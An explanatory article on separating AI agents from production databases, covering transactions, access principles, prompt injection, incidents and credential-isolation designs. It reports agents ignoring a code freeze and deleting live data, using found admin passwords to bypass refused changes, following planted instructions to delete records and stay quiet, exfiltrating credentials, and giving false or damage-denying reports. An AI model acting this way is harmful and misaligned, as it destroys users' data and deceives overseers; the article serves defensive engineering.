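# Separating AI agents from production databases: what each kind of isolation protects and how it weakens

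## What is being separated from what?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text for its next choice. Companies now connect agents to their production databases, the live databases the business runs on, because much office work consists of looking up and changing records. Separation means limiting what an agent can read or change in those databases. Engineers can put the agent on its own machine, give it a copy of the data, restrict its account, or hold back its changes until something else has checked them. Most of these techniques are based on ideas decades older than language models, from the time when many users first had to share one computer.

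For example, a retailer might use an AI agent to read customers' support tickets, look up their orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that one of the two lamps in her order arrived broken. She paid $80 for the pair, so she should get a $40 refund to the card she used.

### The two sides

The reasoning engine is on one side. It consists of the language model and the harness, the program that calls the model in a loop, feeds it text and passes on its requests. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same support ticket can therefore lead to a $40 refund on one run and an $80 refund on another. Operators can set many models to take the most likely token every time, which removes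 most of this variation, but rewording the complaint slightly may still change the action.

The other side is the system of record, the production database and surrounding services that hold the authoritative version of orders, balances and customer data. Its code applies fixed rules. An O'Reilly article illustrates the contrast with a trading agent that misreads a decimal separator and turns a position of 15.5 units of a cryptocurrency into an order for 15,500, worth about $40 million. A few lines of ordinary code reject the order because it exceeds a $50,000 limit. A better model would make this mistake less often, but the limit blocks every order above $50,000, however the model arrived at the number.

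### Transactions, and the wrong kind of isolation

To record a refund, a database has to add the refund, lower the amount still refundable on the order and write a line in the audit history. A crash halfway through would leave the records inconsistent. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and then a single act binds them all. In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), Haerder and Reuter listed the four properties that a transaction must have and gave them the acronym ACID.

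Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that a completed transaction leaves only legal results, where "legal" means allowed by rules the designers have written down, such as that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Isolation hides the events inside a transaction from other transactions running at the same time. The tutorial for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, gives the example of a program that adds up the balances of all a bank's branches while money is moving between two of them. The program must not count the debit at one branch and miss the credit at the other. Durability means that the results of a completed, or "committed", transaction survive any later malfunction, so the database writes the changes to disk before it reports success.

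In databases, "isolation" already has a specific meaning, as the I in ACID. Transaction isolation governs what simultaneous transactions can see of one another's unfinished work. It doesn't control who may run a transaction or on what data, so an agent with an administrator's password could delete every order the retailer has ever taken without violating transaction isolation. "Separation" is the safer word for limiting what an agent can reach, because it avoids confusion between the two.

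The ACID properties also don't ensure that a transaction is a good decision. An $80 refund for one broken lamp breaks no rule, since the customer did pay $80, so the database will commit and preserve it. Haerder and Reuter wrote that once a transaction with faulty data has committed, only a countertransaction can remove its effects. Gray called these compensating transactions, and distinguished them from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, that no software can undo. A payout to a customer's card comes close to being one of these real actions. The retailer can record a correction in its own books within seconds, but getting the money back is harder.

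Transactions are also short. Haerder and Reuter had in mind transactions lasting between 10 milliseconds and a second, while an agent may take far longer to read an order and decide what to do. Keeping a transaction open that long can make other users wait, so the read and the refund are normally separate transactions, and ACID doesn't guarantee anything about the time between them. If a human colleague refunds the lamp during that time, the agent is working from out-of-date information about the order.

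### One refund, from ticket to database

When the ticket arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model outputs a request for it. In this example, one tool looks up orders and another issues refunds. Many harnesses get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for making tools available to a model.

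The model returns text in an agreed format that names the look-up tool and the order number. Nothing has happened in the database yet. The harness parses the text and runs the function, which connects to the database using a credential (a password or key that identifies the calling account). The database checks whether that account may read the orders table and sends back the rows. The harness adds the rows to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the output names the refund tool and an amount. The function opens a transaction, and the database checks permissions and rules again before committing it. The payment service then sends the money. The harness calls the model one last time, and the model writes the reply to the customer.

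The model has no connection to the database or any other system. It produces text, and other components either act on that text or block it. The component that blocks a forbidden request is the enforcement point, which can be the harness, the tool's code, the account's permissions, or the database's rules. A line in the prompt telling the model never to refund more than $100 is not an enforcement point, because if the model's output violates it, nothing else stops the refund. The O'Reilly article summarizes this as "Prompts are not permissions" and recommends treating the agent's output like a form submitted by an untrusted user, with the credentials held by the software that checks the form.

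Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It calls the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which the system can therefore hold to account, a "principal". In a simple set-up, the principal that reaches the retailer's database is the support service's account, which is the same for every ticket. The database's permission check doesn't include the customer or the text that prompted the refund.

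### Four things to separate

The route suggests four places to put distance between the reasoning engine and the system of record.

An agent can be separated from a production database in four ways. The first is by where the agent's code runs. If the harness lets the model execute programs, it matters a good deal whether they run on the machine that holds the database passwords. The second is by which copy of the data the agent sees: the live orders, a replica that follows them, last night's snapshot, or a branch, which is a writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original. The third is by whose authority the agent uses: an administrator's, a support clerk's, or that of the customer who wrote the ticket. The fourth is by whether the agent's changes take effect at once or only after a rule or a person has approved them.

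An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. If a support agent runs in a sealed container on its own server but has an administrator's password to the live database, only the place where its code runs is separate. Its blast radius, everything a single wrong or hostile action could damage or disclose, is still the whole database.

Each kind of separation can be physical or logical. Physical separation uses different machines, networks, accounts or stored copies, while logical separation relies on permissions, interfaces or rules on shared infrastructure. Engineers were already weighing the two by the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked to find ways for users with different security clearances to share computers. The Air Force was paying for separate computers for separate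 applications, and for clearing all users of a machine to the level of the most secret data on it. The panel thought that trustworthy sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

Physical separation is easier to reason about than logical separation, but it is never complete for a useful agent. Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" only for a system in which no information or control flows between compartments, and an agent isolated that way could not read or refund an order. There has to be some path between the agent and the database, such as a network route, a nightly copying job or a refund service that accepts requests. Permissions and rules determine what can pass along that path, so even a design built from separate machines depends on logical separation there.

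### Ideas from the 1970s and 1980s

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, least privilege and complete mediation, come up constantly in this field. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is worth having even if nobody attacks the system. The support agent, for example, needs to read orders and create refunds, but not to change prices or read staff salaries. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. To do this, the system must have a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The principle also makes stored permission decisions suspect, because authority may have changed since the last check.

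Anderson's report describes a reference monitor, which stands between programs and everything they might use and checks each attempted access against a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while acting on a user's behalf, and with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine.

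By these standards, a language model cannot be the reference monitor for its own actions, because the text of a ticket can alter its behaviour and nobody can analyse the model completely. The permission check inside a database is a far better candidate because it runs on every query, whatever the model has produced. It is still not ideal, because a modern database server is much larger than the system that Anderson rejected for its size.

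Anderson's panel also shifted attention to malicious users who already had legitimate access. Earlier defences, which put a barrier around the computer and its users, were useless against them. An agent with a valid credential is in the same position as such a user when it goes wrong. The panel thought the computers of the time could serve these users safely if they were given only a query system and could not write their own programs, provided the people who built the system could be trusted.

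The remaining idea concerns programs that are not malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

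Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority for them. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it "became wrong", in Hardy's words, when the staff added the licence. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its use, so that the compiler would write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied.

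The support agent is the same kind of deputy. A customer has no right to see a stranger's order, but the agent's account can read every order. If the look-up tool accepts any order number, a customer can use the agent's authority to see a stranger's order just by putting its number in a support ticket.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the rows from the database as one run of text, whereas with a compiler it is clear which part of the input is the file name. In prompt injection, someone writes text to make a model follow their instructions and places it where the model will read it. For example, a ticket might include, below the complaint about the lamp, a sentence claiming that company policy now calls for a full refund.

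Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types fragments of SQL into, say, a search box, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that this fix relies on the database engine distinguishing instructions from data. A language model makes no such distinction, because in it "there is only ever 'next token'". The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and describes the model as an "inherently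 confusable deputy".

Developers label the parts of a prompt as system instructions, user input or tool output. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, even when the label contradicts it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

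The weakness appears even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and types a casual remark on the next line, and counted how often the remark ended up in the edited text. Every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Putting markers around the pasted text lowered the rate to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers lowered both to zero, though one smaller model stayed at 12%. These are editing errors and the remarks contained no requests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would obey a hostile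 ticket. The results do show that a model's ability to tell where a text came from depends heavily on how the harness presents it.

The success rate of deliberate attacks varies widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, that an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Where the model operated a graphical interface, the attack had a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but rated its overall resistance as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors. A run of failed attacks is also weak evidence that a system is secure. Anderson had already made this point about the teams that tested the Air Force's computers by trying to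 break in, arguing that when such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify five boundaries at which an agent can lose its isolation. David C in effect advises designers to stop relying on the one inside the prompt and to put their effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. David C's article also cites a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The retailer can follow this rule exactly for order lookups by letting the agent see only what the customer who wrote the ticket could see. Refunds are harder because customers may not issue their own, and the retailer wants the agent to issue them. The agent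 therefore needs some authority that the customer lacks, and the customer's text can influence how the agent uses it. To judge the resulting risk, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

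## What can go wrong when an agent reaches a production database directly?

Suppose the retailer connects its support agent the quickest way, by giving it a password to the live database and permission to read and change every table. An attacker or a mistake could then cause harm, which security engineers sort into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when somebody reads data they aren't allowed to see. Integrity fails when records are wrong, missing or changed without authority. Availability fails when staff or customers can't use the system or its data when they need to.

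The retailer faces six main threats.

1. Mistaken destruction. A manager asks the agent to clear old test orders out of the staging database, a rehearsal copy of the live one, and the agent deletes the live orders instead. This needs no attacker. It harms integrity, because the records are gone, and availability, because the warehouse can't ship orders it can't look up. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models ordinary-looking database tasks, many of them with a trap. In one task a nightly revenue report kept failing because five orders had negative totals. In at least 19 of 612 runs, the agent deleted production orders while trying to fix it.

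2. Disclosure caused by injected text. A ticket includes a sentence telling the agent to add the name and address from another order to its reply. The order belongs to a stranger, and the agent complies. This needs an attacker and harms confidentiality. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, catalogued 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial agent products. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of them, and it disclosed data in 44 cases.

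3. Unauthorised changes caused by injected text. A ticket tells the agent to redirect somebody else's parcel to the attacker's address. This also needs an attacker. It harms integrity, and availability too if the text calls for a deletion. In 27 of the 76 injections that Wang and colleagues catalogued, the attack changed a system without authorisation. Kaya and colleagues planted a support note that told "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order and keep quiet about it. On four SQL databases, agents that read the note followed it in 35 to 48 percent of runs. Their models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to the largest current models.

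4. Theft of credentials. The database password is in a configuration file on the agent's server. An injected instruction leads the agent to print the file in its reply, and the attacker then connects to the database without going through the agent or its tools. The theft needs an attacker. It harms confidentiality at once, and integrity and availability as well if the account can write. Agents also leak or misuse credentials when nobody is attacking. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, found 44 reports of leaked secrets among the failures of coding agents. In one, an agent trying to fix a connection error sent production secrets to an external service's logs. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with restricted accounts came across it in 106 runs and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the database had refused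 them, and in April 2026 an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a production database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

5. Overload of the live system. A customer asks how much she has spent over the years, and the agent writes a query that reads every order the retailer has ever taken. The query times out, the harness tries it again, and the checkout slows down for everybody. This harms availability and needs no attacker, though a hostile ticket could provoke it. The evidence here is thin. Al Hasan and Biswas found 14 cases of exhausted computing resources among 547 failures. In their example, an agent detected a process that was using the equivalent of four processor cores, and then started more background servers.

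6. A valid transaction that is the wrong one. The agent makes the $80 refund for one broken lamp, or sends the correct $40 to another customer's card. This needs no attacker and harms integrity. Wang and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000 that an agent made by mistake. None of the five current models they tested repeated it in their reconstruction, although a small older model did. An injected sentence could also produce the $80 refund, which would then belong under threat 3, but the rows in the database would be the same.

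### Replit, July 2025

The best-known case of mistaken destruction happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, a service where users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The app's database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles.

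Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. By SaaStr's count, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. After nine days of work on the app, some of the agent's database queries returned no results, and it then ran commands that deleted the live data.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and the data came back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune reported that he had recovered the data manually, but his own post is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and its effect on databases. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation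 on backups, which may explain its wrong answer.

The freeze was only an instruction in the prompt. Replit used a single database for development and for the live app, so the agent's everyday experiments ran on the real records, which it had permission to delete. SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so nothing could block the model's output before it reached the data. The data survived because, as Kaya and colleagues observe, the agent could not reach the layer used to restore it.

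Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, add staging environments and improve its rollback system. It would also give the agent access to the company's documentation and add a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the model produced, while better rollback would only have made recovery easier. Replit's documentation says the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode is a real code freeze.

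The Stack was sceptical of the incident. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and the magazine thought "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project. Wang and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence by recreating the incident. In their version, a user reports during a code freeze that the search for executives is broken. The project's tests recreate the table of executives in the live site's database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases all 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, every record survived.

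The comparison is good evidence that a shared database is enough to cause this kind of loss, even with models a year newer than Lemkin's. It doesn't confirm the original sequence of events, because in SaaStr's account the agent issued destructive commands after seeing empty results, whereas in the reconstruction a routine test caused the damage as a side effect.

### A production address in the wrong place, July 2026

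A year later, another agent emptied a live database, this time with no freeze in force. The developer described it on Reddit, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, preserves the opening of the post in *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had heard a lot about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decided to try it, and lost the entire database "within 10 mins".

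Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), published on a Russian security news site. The developer had connected the agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, directly to a live database hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. For this it used Prisma, a tool that records the structure as a series of migrations, or scripts that add or alter tables.

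Older versions of Prisma work out what a database should look like by replaying all the migrations in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article on Prisma's own blog. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but hosting services often don't allow that, so somebody has to supply an address. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's.

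Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared. Two tables were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the old migrations did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the personal project's content came back from backups and copies stored elsewhere, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

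Antipov's headline describes the agent as confusing production with a test environment. The command fits that description, but Antipov does not establish how the live address got into that field. Madden blames the tools more than the agents. Prisma's manual warned against using the live address for the shadow database, yet a single wrong entry could still erase real data without a confirmation prompt. Madden argues that on-screen warnings also help little, because the error message that stops an automated run often names the option that overrides it. Prisma had a commercial reason to make this case, since it was promoting a new version with no shadow database and no reset command. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

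Lemkin had forbidden the deletion in his instructions, but there is no sign in the reports that the second developer had forbidden anything. In both cases, the agent had access to live data while doing development work that did not require it.

### Counting incidents

The retailer can't judge from two stories which threats deserve the most attention, and several groups of researchers have tried to count incidents. General collections of AI incidents need a lot of sorting first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined the AI Incident Database with a similar repository, AIAAIC, for a total of 3,754 records. Searching for agents narrowed these to 979, and removing duplicates left 950. The paper then rejected 255 of these, for example because the system was not an agent.

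Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 developer reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use. Of these, 170 involved lost data, and 134 involved an irreversible command that the user had not authorised. The lost data included source code and other files as well as databases. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

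Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent caused harm in real use. Sixty-two involved no attacker, and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases, compared with 10 of disclosure. These figures make threats 1 and 6 look far more pressing than threats 2 and 3.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger share of attacks than Wang and colleagues' catalogue. It collects 487 records of events disclosed since 2022, including 81 in which a generative AI system acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of those 81, 44 were attacks and 34 were failures without an adversary. Part of the difference arises because Wang and colleagues list ten attack campaigns separately from their 72 incidents, but even with those ten included, attackers were behind only 20 of 82 cases. The two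 teams searched different sources over different periods, and the share of incidents with an attacker evidently depends a good deal on such choices. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

There is particular reason to distrust the low count of real prompt injections. A company notices at once when its orders table is empty, but it may never notice that an agent sent one customer's address to another. By contrast, researchers look for injection attacks and publish the ones that work. Kumar and colleagues found that one independent research site supplied the largest share of their records, and that sources seldom report safeguards that worked.

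Individual records are often wrong as well. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Two reports conflicted with their sources. One attributed the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in an international incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back.

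Some of the explanations in these records come from the agents themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent in the Replit incident wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and most retellings repeat the word "panicked". A model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may or may not match the real cause. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes finding a Supabase database empty after stopping a command. The only evidence of the cause is the agent's statement that it had deleted everything while trying to reset an administrator's password.

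Kaya and colleagues measured how far such statements can be trusted by comparing each agent's final report with the state of the database before and after the run. Of 739 runs that caused damage, 123 ended without a report, nearly all because the agent had used up its allotted turns. The other 616 runs produced reports, at least 26 of which missed or denied the damage. Most reports passed the check, but they only had to name something that had changed, so some of those may also be misleading.

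The most serious gap is that nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. The developer who lost 22 tables said that earlier models had worked on the same project and "never wiped my database", but no catalogue includes those sessions. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Without knowing how many agents were at work in each period, it is impossible to say whether the risk per task rose or fell.

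Experiments count every run, but researchers chose the tasks because something could go wrong in them. In the reconstructions by Wang and colleagues, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions when the hazard was present, and in at most 1 percent when it was absent. To forecast how often the support agent would cause such harm, the retailer would need to know how often an ordinary ticket leads to such a hazard.

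## What does it protect to run the agent on separate machines, without credentials?

In the retailer's quick set-up, the support agent runs on a server that also holds the database password, so a single injected instruction to read a file can expose the password. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case from an exercise on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary-looking set-up steps, along with instructions to read the file with the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped this, namely a network rule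 to block the upload and a boundary to keep the credentials file out of reach.

The retailer can run the agent on a physically separate machine, so that code the agent executes can't read the production machines' files, and it can store passwords where the agent can't read them. It needs both measures because an agent with the password can use it from any server, and one running on the database server may find the password even if it wasn't given it.

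### From a container to no connection

A container, the weakest of the usual arrangements, gives a program its own view of a machine's files, network and running programs. Code inside can't open a password file elsewhere on the machine unless somebody has shared that file with the container. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, and Anthropic's *Secure deployment* warns that a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code break out. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting the container's requests to the kernel and handling most of them itself, so an attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first.

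A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. An attacker who breaks that kernel must also get past the hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machines, before reaching anything else on the computer. Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running virtual machines, can still start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the quality of the hypervisor and its simulated devices.

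Containers and virtual machines protect the computer that runs the agent's code, but not the cloud account that the computer belongs to, where one administrative command can delete a database server and sometimes its backups. Running the agent in a separate cloud account, with its own users and permissions, protects against this. A thief with an administrator's token for the agent's account could destroy the agent's machines, but not the production database, unless somebody had granted access from one account to the other.

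The next protection is a separate network with an outbound-only gateway. The agent's machines accept no incoming connections and have no direct route to the internet. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic except to one proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved addresses and logs them. Code that has obtained a customer list therefore can't send it directly to an attacker's server.

An agent can still leak data through an approved address. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine with a list of approved addresses that had to include Anthropic's own service. A hostile file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Following the instructions, the agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the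 upload because the address was on the list. The hypervisor worked as designed, and the failure was in the proxy, which Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there, and Cowork's proxy rejects any key other than the session's own.

A one-way link lets data leave the production network but lets nothing back in. The hardware version, called a data diode, is typically a fibre-optic cable with a light source at the production end and only a sensor at the other. An agent on the receiving side can't change production records through the link, even if an attacker controls it, but it can disclose any data it has received.

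The strongest arrangement is an air gap, meaning the agent has no connection to the database. The agent then works only on data that people carry to it, so it cannot look up a current order. In practice, air gaps tend to weaken as people find reasons to carry things across.

Isolation also makes it harder for defenders to monitor the agent. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The reason was that the virtual machine confining the agent also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

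### How Anthropic took its agent service apart

A company that wants this kind of separation has to decide where to run each part of the agent. The best-documented example is Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs long tasks for its customers. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, explains why the company rebuilt the service.

The original design put the harness, the sandbox for running code written by the model, and the session (the record of everything that has happened in the task) in one container. This was simple to build, and the agent could edit files directly. But if the container failed, the session was lost. From outside, engineers couldn't distinguish a bug in the harness from a dropped network message or a dead container. To do so, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held customers' data, so in effect nobody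 could debug it.

Anthropic originally ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens, which an attacker could then use to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but thought this would rely on assumptions about what a model couldn't do with a limited token, while models kept getting better. Instead, it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

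In the new design, the harness, the sandbox and the session log are separate. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox dies, the harness passes an error message to the model, which can request a new one. The harness adds each event to the log as the task proceeds. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last event.

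Suppose the retailer built its support agent on this service and offered its refund function through MCP. A refund would take the following path.

1. The model outputs a request to refund $40 on the order.
2. The harness records the request in the session log and sends it to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the token to look up the refund service's credential in a vault, a separate encrypted store.
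4. The proxy attaches the credential and calls the refund service.
5. The refund service checks the credential, makes the change and returns a result, which reaches the model as text.

The credential never enters the model's context, the harness or the sandbox. An attacker who took over the sandbox and read every file in it would not find the key to the refund service.

The April design handled code repositories differently. The service used each repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox, then put the token in the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, so the agent could send its changes back without handling the token. Anthropic's post doesn't explain what would stop code in the sandbox from reading those settings. By June, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) listed repository tokens among the credentials that stay in the vault.

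*Securing Claude Managed Agents*, a review by the security firm Pluto Security, provides some outside evidence for the design. It rated the vault as the service's strongest security property and reported that an agent couldn't list what its vault contained. It also found that the default settings let the sandbox contact any address on the internet, so a customer who kept them would have poorly protected data even though the credentials were well protected.

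### Why separation made the service faster

In this case the delay before a response fell, although extra boundaries usually add delay because each one requires a network call. Anthropic measured the time to first token, from when the service accepts a task to the first piece of the model's reply. The median dropped by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, exceeded by only 5% of sessions, dropped by more than 90%.

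In the old design the harness ran in the container, so the model couldn't start in any session until the service had copied the code repository, started the processes and fetched pending events, even if the task didn't need to run any code. In the new design the model starts as soon as the harness has read the session log. The service prepares a container only for sessions that use one, and Anthropic says this preparation can continue while the model is working. The slowest starts probably improved most because they had the longest container set-ups, though Anthropic doesn't break the figures down.

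The gain therefore came from no longer making the model wait for a sandbox, and its size depended on how slow the old arrangement was. A retailer whose harness already runs continuously on a server has no such wait, so separation would only add calls to the proxy. The figures don't include how long whole tasks take, but they do show that separation doesn't have to make an agent slower to respond. A support agent that only looks up orders and requests refunds might never need a container.

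### Placeholders for keys

Many command-line programs won't run without a key in their environment. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a way to use them without giving the sandbox the key. The sandbox holds a meaningless placeholder, which the program puts into its request as if it were the key. As the request leaves, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the customer has approved the destination host for that key. Customers can also restrict the replacement to the request's headers. This is safer because agents often assemble the body from the material they are working on, which gives hostile text more opportunity to misdirect the key.

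Docker's *Manage credentials* documents the same pattern for the company's agent sandboxes. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, though, agents in most production deployments still carried their tokens with them in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that KERNEL, which runs web browsers for AI agents, uses placeholders to connect an agent to the databases where the company tracks usage and customer conversations, so that the agent can flag sudden surges.

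Placeholders work only for programs that send the key unchanged. Some programs instead send a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. A standard PostgreSQL login has the same problem, because the program proves that it knows the password without sending it. The retailer would do better to give the password to a small service outside the sandbox, which connects to the database and offers the agent a tool for using it.

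The replacement also works in only one direction. Anthropic warns that if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the token comes back into the sandbox in readable form, where an injected instruction could get it. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. Docker has a setting that deliberately passes real tokens into the sandbox, and notes that it reduces the isolation of credentials. Someone who turns it on to run a program that won't otherwise work loses much of the proxy's protection.

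### One-way and brokered designs from industry

Operators of power stations and waterworks have long had to share data with office networks without letting those networks reach the machinery. Their control systems, known as operational technology, can injure people when they go wrong. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance uses a standard model that divides a company's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to warn that a machine is likely to fail. Language models typically work at the business levels, on data that may have come from the plant. The guidance says that language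 models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments.

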